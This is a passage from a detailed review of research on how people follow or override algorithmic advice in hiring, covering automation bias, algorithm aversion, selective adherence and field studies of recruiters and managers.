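A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. The average was 0.45 when people thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 if they thought the advice came from an algorithm and to 149 if they thought it came from people. People usually do best to give one other person's estimate about half the weight, and an average of several hundred guesses deserves more. So these participants preferred the algorithm's advice to other people's but still gave it too little weight.

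The experiments in the two papers differed in design. Dietvorst and colleagues mostly had participants make an all-or-nothing choice between the algorithm and their own judgment, after many had watched the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues compared the algorithm with other advisers, let people move their estimates part of the way toward the advice, and in this first experiment showed them none of the algorithm's errors. They point out that people in the earlier studies who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose the human. In their own later experiments, the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. Experienced professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and lost accuracy as a result.

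Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on what they know about its performance. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed data behind the claim that patients always prefer human medical providers. People preferred the AI when they knew it performed better, and preferred the human only when both had equally good records. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split roughly evenly between choosing a human and choosing an algorithm. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not.

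In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. Managers may likewise be more willing to use a good tool if they can override it. This would be a reason for the recommend-only rule that has little to do with catching mistakes.

These results probably mean that the same manager can show both failings. She may distrust a score that contradicts her impression of somebody she has interviewed, particularly if the tool's last recommendation turned out badly, and still accept hundreds of scores for people she knows nothing about. An average weight of 0.45 can also hide both failings, because a manager who moves 45% of the way towards every piece of advice relies too little on the good advice and too much on the bad.

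### Following advice that fits a stereotype

A reviewer may also follow the system more readily when its advice fits what she already believes about a group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, call this selective adherence. A manager who expects little of older workers, for example, might accept a low score for an older applicant but question the same score for a younger one.

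This could make a fair tool produce unfair results. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 100 older and 100 younger applicants, and the manager reverses the decision for 20 of the older applicants and 40 of the younger ones. His review corrects 60 mistakes, so the decisions are more accurate, but it also puts older applicants at a disadvantage that the tool's errors did not create. His overall override rate would not show this difference between the groups.

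The evidence for selective adherence is mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. The second, with 904 participants, confirmed this and found that people followed advice more when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits, and the researchers suspect the scandal had made officials more alert to the problem. That is plausible, but the effect may also be less reliable than the second experiment suggested.

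Alon-Barkat and Busuioc interpret their results as showing no automation bias. This interpretation is compatible with the results of Skitka and colleagues, who compared an automated aid with no aid rather than with a human expert, because people may defer too much to both automated and human advisers.

### Combined performance across 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is the arrangement the recommend-only rule requires.

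The researchers used Hedges' *g*, which expresses differences in performance in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared. People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64, a medium to large improvement, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23. Both results are averages over experiments that varied widely.

The relevant figure for an employer depends on what it would do without the rule. If its managers would otherwise decide unaided, the first comparison suggests that giving them a tool will usually help. If the software would otherwise decide, the relevant comparison is with the AI alone, and whether adding a person helped depended mostly on which of the two performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat them by 0.46, but when the AI did, adding a person made its results worse by 0.54.

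Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people were 55% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate. In identifying birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. By the accuracy formula, the people identifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes, even if they overturned none of its correct answers. The people judging hotel reviews overturned more correct answers than they corrected mistakes. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

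Results also depended on the type of task. For decisions among fixed options, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. For creative tasks, such as writing, they did better by 0.19, but the gain was not statistically significant. Accepting or rejecting an applicant is a decision among fixed options, while drafting a job advertisement is closer to a creative task.

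It is less clear whether hiring resembles the hotel-review task or the bird task. Dietvorst and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 136 studies in which algorithms were on average about 10% more accurate than people at predicting human health and behaviour, so the hotel-review task is the more worrying comparison for a recruiter who has only a CV. A manager who has worked with an employee for years has information the tool lacks, and may be more like the people identifying birds.

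### Explanations from language models

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to combined performance, although an explanation ought to help a reviewer notice when a recommendation has no good basis. Most of those experiments predate the wide use of language models, which can write a fluent reason for almost any recommendation.

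Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. People relied more on the model's answer when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, even though the extra length did not make the answer more accurate.

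Fluent explanations seem to increase deference, but this is not always harmful. Suppose an explanation lowers the share of correct recommendations that a reviewer wrongly overrides from 10% to 5%, and the share of wrong recommendations that she corrects from 40% to 30%. The accuracy of the final decisions rises from 82.5% to 85.3% if the system is 85% accurate, but falls from 70% to 69% if it is only 60% accurate. In both cases she catches fewer of the system's mistakes and probably feels better informed.

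The effort of disagreeing also affects whether people follow advice. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports, and could accept each figure or flag it as wrong. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures. An employer that asks managers to justify every override, but not every approval, may create the same incentive. In the same experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

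### From the laboratory to a manager

Most of these participants were students or online workers who earned course credit or a few dollars. A manager has more at stake and may know things that an experimenter couldn't supply. But she is also busier, and she may have a boss who paid for the tool and wants her to use it. The experiments don't show which of these differences matter more.

Mistakes are also easier to identify in a laboratory. The students' gauges were always right, so following the aid when it contradicted the gauges was an error. A manager has a CV, an interview and a score, all of them unreliable. If she likes a candidate but changes her mind after seeing a low score, she may be right. Experiments with known answers can show that people miss clear contradictions, but they are little help in deciding how much weight a score deserves when the other evidence is ambiguous.

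Managers also get less feedback than Dietvorst's participants, who lost confidence in the model because they saw every mistake it made. A manager seldom sees the tool's wrong rejections, so she might come to distrust its recommendations to hire but keep trusting its rejections, even though she has no evidence that they are more accurate.

The flight task results are nevertheless a serious problem for the legal definitions of human review. Skitka's students were free to ignore the aid, and they had training in the task, accurate information on the same screen and a warning that the aid could fail. These conditions roughly match the authority, competence and information that European and American rules require. The students still missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to report. They had only about ten seconds for each event, so a manager who spends half an hour on one file should do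 better, but that advantage is lost if the manager confirms a dismissal within a minute.

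## Experiments with recruiters and hiring managers

Recruiters fairly often accept wrong advice about job applicants, much as the students in Skitka's simulator accepted wrong instructions. They also reject a good deal of correct advice. Five studies have tested people on hiring decisions, and four included professionals, but the most widely quoted figure comes from an experiment on members of the public.

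### Racially biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct an AI that prefers applicants of one race. The 528 participants in the United States screened applicants for 16 occupations, eight well paid, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, and eight badly paid, such as housekeeper and usher.

For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the applicants were men with about equal qualifications. Two were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, which participants could tell from the applicants' names and the associations they belonged to. The fifth applicant was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any response that included this person. Each remaining response therefore included both men from one group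 and one from the other, and the researchers measured how often participants picked both White men.

Each participant judged candidates for four vacancies, the first without advice. For the other three, in random order, a simulated AI gave neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. When neutral, it recommended one White and one non-White man. When severely biased, it recommended both men from one group and neither from the other. To set a realistic level for the moderate bias, the researchers had three real language models rank résumés. The models favoured White men about 74% of the time for the well-paid jobs and 77% for the badly paid ones. Some participants saw the same biases in reverse.

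| AI's advice | Picked both White men, well-paid jobs | Picked both White men, badly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White men | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White men | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards White men | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias towards non-White men | 9% | 14% |

These percentages are estimates from a statistical model of 1,526 decisions. Participants chose White and non-White men at similar rates when they had no advice or neutral advice. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices closely matched the AI's preferences, so human review removed almost none of the bias.

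### What the 90% figure measures

The 90% figure comes from the severe condition for well-paid jobs. It means that participants picked both men from the favoured group about 90% of the time, not that 90% of the people they picked came from that group. Since everyone also had to pick at least one man from the other group, the favoured group's share of interviews rose from about 50% to 63%. A man from the favoured group had a 95% chance of an interview, and an equally qualified man from the other group had a 55% chance. Without the AI, each would have had about a 75% chance.

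That is still a large disadvantage, and it could be larger in practice. Wilson and colleagues gave participants three places for four qualified people. With only two places, someone who followed the severely biased advice would have interviewed nobody from the other group.

The participants had little reason to resist the advice. The four men were equally qualified, so following the AI never meant passing over a better applicant. Each participant also saw severely biased advice for only one vacancy, where the two recommendations looked reasonable. An unbiased tool that picked two of the four men at random would choose two from the same group a third of the time. The experiment therefore shows that human review can fail to stop bias, but not that people ignore clear evidence of it. Somebody reviewing a single shortlist cannot detect this kind of bias, because that requires comparing recommendations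 across many vacancies, as an employer can.

Participants who called the AI's recommendations unimportant were not consistently protected from its bias. Severely biased advice that fitted racial stereotypes changed their choices by only about 4 percentage points on average, while severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by about 49 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice a bias more easily when it is familiar, but the analysis was exploratory, so this explanation still needs testing.

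### Taking an implicit association test first

About half the participants took an implicit association test before screening the résumés, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures when, for example, they have to press the same key for pictures of White people and high-status words. Some employers use it in training on unconscious bias.

Taking the test first seemed to make choices less stereotyped. Participants' preference for Black and Hispanic men for well-paid jobs rose by about 13 percentage points, and their preference for Asian men for badly paid jobs fell by about the same amount. But this evidence is weak, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, although the effect of taking the test first did differ significantly between well-paid and badly paid jobs overall. Taking the test first also did not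 clearly weaken the AI's influence, because the effect of the AI's advice did not differ significantly with the timing of the test. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices.

Other features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to employers. The participants were online workers who earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and most had little or no experience of hiring. No real applicant gained or lost an interview. The AI gave yes-or-no recommendations instead of scores, and all the applicants in the main comparison were men. Participants may also have been unusually even-handed without AI. Wilson and colleagues cite an American field experiment from 2004 in which résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. If an employer's recruiters discriminate like that, neutral recommendations might make their choices fairer.

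### Discriminatory advice to professionals

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. According to the Commission's abstract, they were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair. EU Policy Lab (2025), the part of the Joint Research Centre that ran the study, reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it.

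An earlier account by EU Policy Lab (2024) gives a different impression, saying that the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice. The two accounts are compatible if the professionals followed both kinds of AI at the same low rate. For example, someone who followed one in five recommendations from each would ignore most of the advice, but would reject the discriminatory AI's recommendations no more often than the other's.

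The right remedy depends on where the bias comes from. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, nearly all the bias came from the AI, so an employer could remove most of it by fixing the tool. In the European experiment, some gender bias remained even with a fair AI, which suggests that it came from the professionals. Telling them to be more sceptical of the software would do little to reduce that bias, and could increase it if they rejected fair recommendations.

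### Wrong advice about the better applicant

Advice can also be wrong simply because it recommends the weaker applicant. In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) asked 694 French professionals who screen applicants to compare two fictitious résumés for a job as an HR manager, one of which fitted the job description better than the other. Some participants received no advice. The others received a recommendation for one of the applicants, either from the head of a recruitment agency or from an algorithm by an invented start-up.

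Without advice, 35.8% of participants ranked the less suitable applicant first. This share rose to 40% when the human expert wrongly recommended that applicant, and to 55.4% when the algorithm did. Yet participants said they trusted the human expert more.

What recruiters said differed from what they did, but "distrust" is too strong a word for their attitude toward the algorithm. When the advice was right, their trust averaged about 6.6 on a nine-point scale for the algorithm and 7.1 for the expert. Trust was only slightly lower when the advice was wrong, so recruiters seem to have missed many of the errors. One explanation the researchers offer is that recruiters trusted an expert a little more in general but thought the algorithm had spotted something they had missed in these two résumés.

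The form of the advice may also have mattered, because a ranking may be easier to adopt than somebody's remarks. The algorithm ranked the applicants by how well they matched the job, while the expert's opinion came as extracts from a telephone conversation.

In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) presented human and AI advice in much the same way and found no significant difference between the two among HR employees. They ran five experiments with 1,403 people in total. Four used students, and one used 242 HR employees with an average of about three years' experience. Participants judged 16 applicants for a job as head of quality management at a car company. Each two-page résumé either met a list of criteria or did not, so every decision had a right answer. The advice was right for 12 of the 16 applicants.

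The HR employees had up to 45 seconds per résumé. They judged 68.2% of applicants correctly without advice, 71.4% when the advice was right and 55.9% when it was wrong. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, about four times the 3.2 points that right advice added. Because the advice was right three times as often as it was wrong, the two effects nearly cancelled out, and employees who received advice did no better overall than those who received none.

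Their catch rate in the accuracy formula was 56% and their false-override rate was 29%. The catch rate was about twice the false-override rate, but it must be more than three times as high for people to improve on advice that is right 75% of the time. They were right 67.5% of the time, and would have been right 75% of the time if they had followed every recommendation. If they had behaved the same way with better advice, the advice would have started to help them once it was right about 80% of the time. The French results imply a similar threshold, although the benefit of right advice there was too small to be statistically significant.

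### Explanations and extra time

Cecil and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people recognise wrong advice. In two of the student experiments, coloured highlighting marked the words that the AI had supposedly relied on. In another, bars showed how far the applicant met each criterion, which participants could compare with the résumé. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved decisions when the advice was wrong. The bars did make people more confident in those decisions. Since accuracy did not rise significantly, the concern is that people felt surer of their mistakes, though they might instead have spotted more errors.

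Removing the time limit didn't help much either. When the advice was wrong, students with 60 seconds per résumé were right in 61% of cases, and students with unlimited time were right in 62%. Colorado's rules treat adequate time as part of the evidence that a reviewer decided independently. Reviewers need time to review a file, but those who have enough may still not use it to check the recommendation.

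Cecil and colleagues acknowledge that participants knew their mistakes would have no real consequences, and that recruiters usually have more discretion than a strict checklist allows. The checklist should have made errors easier to catch than in ordinary hiring, where people disagree about what makes someone suitable. But the lower stakes may have made participants less likely to catch them.

### Whether recruiters decide better with a better tool

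In the working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested the theory that people make less effort when their AI is more accurate. He advertised the job as ordinary screening work for a large organisation and hired 181 freelance recruiters at their normal hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter decided which of 44 applicants to interview for a software engineering job, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew which decisions were correct.

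Recruiters worked without AI or with a tool that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time. They knew how accurate their tool was, and they got feedback on the first 12 applications before the 32 that counted. The main analysis excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Tool | Followed the tool | Accuracy of decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 72.3% | 20 |
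| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Almost always right | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

(The figures for recruiters with a tool combine the average without AI with the paper's estimated effects.)

The recruiters with the 75% accurate tool did slightly better than those with the 85% accurate tool, which is the result behind the paper's title. But the difference in the accuracy of their interview decisions was far from statistically significant (*p* of about 0.5). The difference was borderline (*p* of 0.05 to 0.06) on a ten-point measure that also counted recruiters' confidence. So the paper gives fairly weak evidence that a more accurate tool leads to worse decisions, and stronger evidence that raising a tool's accuracy by ten percentage points may not improve decisions at all.

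The evidence on effort is clearer. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no tool, which doesn't quite fit the image of falling asleep. Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 50% longer. They may have taken its warning about mistakes seriously or needed the time to resolve disagreements with it.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters using the 85% tool would have done more than ten percentage points better if they had always followed it. In his view, they did not defer enough. The clearest example is the recruiters with the nearly perfect tool, who showed algorithm aversion by rejecting about 15% of its recommendations even though they knew it was right more than 99% of the time.

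Collins also doubts that the comparison between the 75% and 85% tools would replicate. Besides giving different numbers, the instructions described one tool as having performed "well" with "some" mistakes and the other as having performed "very well" with "a few". Any of these words could have affected how carefully people worked. He quotes Ethan Mollick's claim, in a popular book, that recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. The working paper's estimates suggest that they made slightly better ones.

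The averages for the 75% tool are also hard to reconcile with the recruiters' 72% accuracy when they worked alone. If they followed the tool 53% of the time and were right 75% of the time, they must have caught about 95% of its mistakes and overturned about 31% of its correct recommendations. For the 85% tool, the same calculation implies that they caught about 52% of the mistakes and overturned about 22% of the correct recommendations. The calculation is rough because the averages are regression estimates, but it is still hard to see how the recruiters could have caught nearly every mistake the 75% tool made. An employer should want to see the result replicated before buying a less accurate tool to keep its recruiters alert.

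### Why the results differ

The table compares the five studies. For the study by Cecil and colleagues, it shows only the experiment with HR employees.

| Study | Participants | Task | Quality of advice | Deference | Effect on fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | 528 online workers in the US | Choose three of five applicants | Neutral, or moderately or severely biased by race | Picked both men from the favoured group 85–91% of the time under severe bias | Choices reproduced most of the AI's racial bias |
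| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany | Hiring or lending decisions | Fair or discriminatory | Equally likely to follow either | Fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it |
| Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux | 694 French professionals | Rank two applicants | Right or wrong | 55% ranked the weaker applicant first on the algorithm's wrong advice, against 36% without advice | Not tested |
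| Cecil and colleagues | 242 HR employees | Judge 16 résumés against criteria | Right 75% of the time | Accepted 44% of wrong and 71% of right recommendations | Not tested |
| Dell’Acqua | 181 freelance recruiters | Judge 44 applicants' mathematical ability | Right 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time | Followed 53%, 74% and 85% of recommendations | Not tested |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how easily people could see that the advice was wrong. Participants in the American experiment had no better applicant to choose, and severely biased advice moved their choices by about 41 percentage points. The French recruiters could see that one résumé was slightly stronger, and wrong advice from the algorithm raised their error rate by about 20 points. The HR employees with a checklist could verify each criterion, and wrong advice raised their error rate by about 12 points. The experiments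 differ in too many ways to test this explanation properly, but it is plausible. Being able to check the advice doesn't always prevent errors, though, since most of Skitka's students followed wrong instructions when accurate gauges were on the same screen.

The strength of a bias should also matter, since a strong bias is easier to notice. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, with German and Turkish applicants, in which people relied on an AI less once they noticed that it was biased. Wilson and colleagues' own results support this only slightly. Participants reproduced moderate bias almost in full, but under severe bias they fell 9 to 15 percentage points short of the AI. Some may have resisted the bias, but the same gap would appear if a few people ignored the advice, because the severely biased AI favoured one group every time and participants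 could not exceed that rate. Moderate bias may be the greater danger in practice, as it is harder to notice and closer to what the real language models produced.

Of the participants in these studies, Dell'Acqua's recruiters had the most at stake, because they earned a bonus for accuracy and believed they were doing normal paid work. They often disagreed with their tools, but at least with the two more accurate tools, their disagreements made the decisions worse. Paying for accuracy gives people a reason to think without giving them the information they need to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. None of these studies varied the stakes while keeping everything else the same, so larger rewards, or having a real applicant's career at stake, might have improved the checking.

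Experience did not reliably protect people either. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that participants who had hired staff before were less susceptible. When the advice was wrong, the HR employees tested by Cecil and colleagues were correct 56% of the time, compared with 58% for students doing the same task. Among the French professionals, those with more recruitment experience were if anything more likely to follow the algorithm's wrong advice, although that result was borderline. Only 5% of them regularly used such systems, so their experience of choosing people had given most of them little practice in judging software. A recruiter's years in the job may therefore be weak evidence that an employer has met a legal requirement of competence.

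### Promotion and performance ratings

None of these five studies asked managers to promote, rate or dismiss an employee, so applying the results to those decisions is partly guesswork. If the visibility of errors explains much of the difference between the hiring experiments, a manager who knows the employee should catch more errors than a recruiter comparing two résumés. But the European experiment suggests that fair software would not fully remove the manager's own biases.

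Managers' attitudes toward algorithms do not reliably predict how they will use automated performance ratings. Although the recruiters Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux studied preferred human advice, they followed the algorithm's mistakes more often than the expert's. The paper also cites research in which people trusted human experts more than algorithms for subjective evaluations of work, but that preference may not lead managers to resist an automated rating. A useful experiment would give managers automated ratings of people they supervise, including some with known errors, and compare the errors they catch with those caught by managers who know the employees only from their files. The researchers would have to ensure that the false ratings did not affect anyone's pay or job.

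## Records of hiring with algorithms at real employers

In a study of 15 companies, managers who more often overruled a hiring test hired people who left sooner. Recruiters at a Danish job portal did better in one respect, because the people they contacted from an algorithm's list included a higher share of women than the top of the list did. These studies follow real applicants, whereas most experiments with recruiters used invented ones. But employers rarely know which decision was right, so researchers have to judge decisions by what happened next, such as whether someone passed an interview or how long they stayed in the job.

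### Formulas and expert judgment

Long before employers bought AI tools, psychologists compared two ways of turning a candidate's test scores, interview ratings and work history into one prediction. A formula combines them the same way for everyone, for instance by averaging them, while an expert weighs them case by case. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples from 17 studies that had tried both methods and recorded how people later performed.

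| Outcome | Correlation with the formula's prediction | Correlation with the expert's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades in education | 0.58 | 0.48 |

A correlation of 0 would mean that the predictions were useless, and 1 that they were perfect. Suppose an employer compares two people picked at random and chooses the one with the better prediction. If predictions and performance follow bell curves, the employer will choose the better worker about 65% of the time using the formula, 59% using the expert and 50% by guessing. Neither method is very good, but the formula's improvement over guessing is more than 50% larger than the expert's.

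The experts knew the jobs and the organisations, and often had more information than the formula used. Their main weakness seems to be inconsistency. An expert may weigh the interview heavily for one candidate and lightly for the next, and these departures from her usual practice tend to be mistakes. Kuncel and colleagues cite earlier research in which a formula built from an expert's past judgments predicted better than the expert did.

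These experts did not see the formula's prediction before making their own, so the figures compare a formula alone with a person alone. The figures are a reason to expect overrides to do harm on average, though selective overrides could still help. The formula's advantage also disappeared for two outcomes under the strictest correction for testing a formula on the sample it was fitted to. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2015), which covers 39 studies, did find assessors' recommendations useful.

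### Overruling a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied what happened at 15 companies when managers could see an algorithm's rating of applicants and overrule it. The companies were hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and how they would handle situations at work. The algorithm then rated them green (high potential), yellow or red. The companies encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

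The companies introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it. Employees hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. Turnover was expensive for these companies because the median employee left after 99 days and had spent the first few weeks in paid training. Managers therefore seem to have hired better with a recommendation than without one, even though they could ignore it.

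The researchers then looked at 91,000 people hired after the test arrived, under 445 managers. For each person hired, they counted one exception for every applicant with a higher rating who went unhired. They divided each manager's total by the most exceptions the manager could have made, because a simple count would be unfair to managers who had few green applicants. Suppose ten people apply, six green, three yellow and one red, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. Four greens go unhired, so hiring the yellow counts as four exceptions. If she had hired the red and two yellows, the worst choice by the test's standard, she would have made 19. Her exception rate is 4/19, or 21%, close to the average of 22%.

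Managers with higher exception rates hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays about 6% shorter, or roughly six days for the median employee. People hired by managers at the 90th percentile of exception rates stayed about 15% less time, or two weeks less, than those hired by managers at the 10th percentile. Locations where managers made more exceptions also gained less from the test. The test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above the average.

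### Whether the managers had good reasons

The data did not include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant only after every green applicant had declined an offer would look as if she had overruled the test. If green applicants are most likely to decline at unpleasant workplaces, where everyone leaves sooner, these false exceptions could account for the pattern. Hoffman and colleagues therefore compared managers at the same location and adjusted for local unemployment and the mix of applicants. The result also held in groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where a manager was less likely to have run out of green applicants.

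Managers might also have noticed that particular green applicants were weak, in which case the people they passed over should have done worse than the people they chose. The researchers could check this only for applicants who were passed over one month and hired later, and these may have been stronger than the greens who were never hired. In this group, greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though this estimate is imprecise. Compared with reds hired ahead of them, greens stayed about 14% longer and yellows about 12% longer.

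The evidence on output doesn't fit the explanation that managers knowingly chose people who would leave sooner but work faster. For about a quarter of hires, at six of the companies, the researchers could see how many tasks each person completed per hour. The average was 8.4. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who completed about 0.1 fewer tasks per hour, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The data rule out all but a tiny gain in speed.

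These checks make it unlikely that most overrides reflected better information, but they do not show that every override was wrong. The researchers compared managers who overruled the test more often with those who did so less often, and did not assign managers to these groups at random. An employer could reasonably limit the number of overrides instead of forbidding them. The managers were also recruiters who generally did not supervise the people they hired, and the job involved working alone on one task. A manager choosing a colleague for a complicated job has more to assess and later learns if the choice was wrong.

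### Letting an algorithm overrule the recruiters

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, describes a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm to predict from résumés who would pass its interviews. Experienced screeners normally chose whom to interview, but the algorithm overruled them in randomly selected cases. The applicants then had face-to-face interviews with employees who did not know how they had been selected.

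Applicants whom the algorithm picked but the screeners would have rejected were 14% more likely to get an offer than applicants whom both picked. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer and, once hired, were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Many of the applicants whom only the algorithm picked had unusual backgrounds, such as a degree from a less prestigious university or no previous experience.

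Cowgill also tested whether the screeners knew something the algorithm missed, in which case combining their judgment with the algorithm's would work better than using the algorithm alone. Their opinions added almost nothing to the algorithm's predictions of who would pass, and he found no group of applicants for whom the screeners judged better than the algorithm. When screeners saw the algorithm's judgment, they chose to defer to it.

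Deferring to the algorithm was probably sensible here. But under WP251, the European guidance on automated decisions, a screener who always defers does not count as real human involvement. A company could try to meet that test by telling its screeners to exercise more judgment, but on this evidence they would pick worse candidates. The conflict is less sharp later in the process, because the human interviewers who decided on offers had met the applicants, while the screeners had only the résumé, which the algorithm could also read.

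Cowgill argues that an algorithm trained on biased decisions can avoid repeating the bias if those decisions were inconsistent. Suppose screeners usually reject graduates of little-known universities but occasionally let one through because they are in a generous mood. The algorithm then has some evidence of how such people perform, and if they do well, it learns to favour them. If the screeners had rejected all of them, the algorithm would have had no such evidence and would probably have copied the bias. His data fit this explanation, since most of the gain came from the kinds of applicants screeners had treated inconsistently.

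### Recruiters and the gender balance of a list

Recruiters at Jobindex, the Danish job portal, can consult an algorithm's list of 100 candidates before they search the database. Kaya and Bogers compared the gender balance of the results using records of 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters consulted the list for 37,070 of these vacancies and skipped it for the rest.

Their measure is the share of available women who were selected divided by the share of available men who were selected. A ratio of 1 means women and men were equally likely to be selected, and a ratio below 1 means women were less likely. The last column below converts each ratio into the percentage of women among those selected, assuming the database contained equal numbers of women and men.

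| Group of candidates | Ratio | Women, if the database were balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the algorithm's list, without review | 0.70 | 41% |
| People the recruiter contacted from the list | 0.79 | 44% |
| People she contacted by searching, after skipping the list | 0.81 | 45% |
| People she contacted by searching, after consulting the list | 0.88 | 47% |
| Everyone she contacted when she consulted the list | 0.85 | 46% |

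(The first row assumes that Jobindex contacted as many people from the top of the list as the recruiter contacted in total.)

Recruiters improved the gender balance of the algorithm's list, but they still contacted fewer women than men from it. In a group of 23, about the average number contacted per vacancy, their review would add less than one woman.

The recruiter was choosing from a list that already contained too few women, but this only partly explains the remaining gap. Even with 40 women among the 100 names, a recruiter could have contacted equal numbers of women and men. She had no easy way to aim for that, because Jobindex hides names, photos and gender in the search results. Her own searches also favoured men when she skipped the list, so her judgment, or the vacancies themselves, tilted the selection towards men, as the algorithm did.

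Looking more closely at candidates seems to have helped. Among those on the list, the ratio rose from 0.65 for candidates whose entries appeared on the recruiter's screen to 0.74 for those whose details she opened and 0.79 for those she contacted. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the algorithm may have learned to favor men from the years when recruiters could still see names and photos.

Kaya and Bogers also conclude that recruiters and the algorithm together produced the fairest results, with a ratio of 0.85 against 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the list. This conclusion is less convincing because recruiters chose when to consult the list, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy looked. The top of the list had a ratio of 0.71 for the vacancies where they consulted it and 0.70 for all vacancies, which implies about 0.68 where they skipped it. So a gap of roughly 0.03 existed before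 any recruiter acted, which could account for most of the final gap of 0.04.

A ratio below 1 does not prove discrimination. If Jobindex had many vacancies for electricians, and most electricians were men, even fair recruiters would contact more men. The mix of vacancies is not the only cause of the gap, though, since in 85% of the 87 job categories women were less likely than men to be contacted. The study does not measure whether the recruiters chose better candidates, because Jobindex knows who replied with interest but not whom its clients hired. More balanced lists did not get fewer positive replies.

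In a field experiment by Avery and co-authors, human evaluators rated women lower than men, but showing the evaluators the applicants' AI scores closed the gap. An employer therefore needs to measure its reviewers' decisions as well as the algorithm's recommendations.

### AI interviews and human decisions

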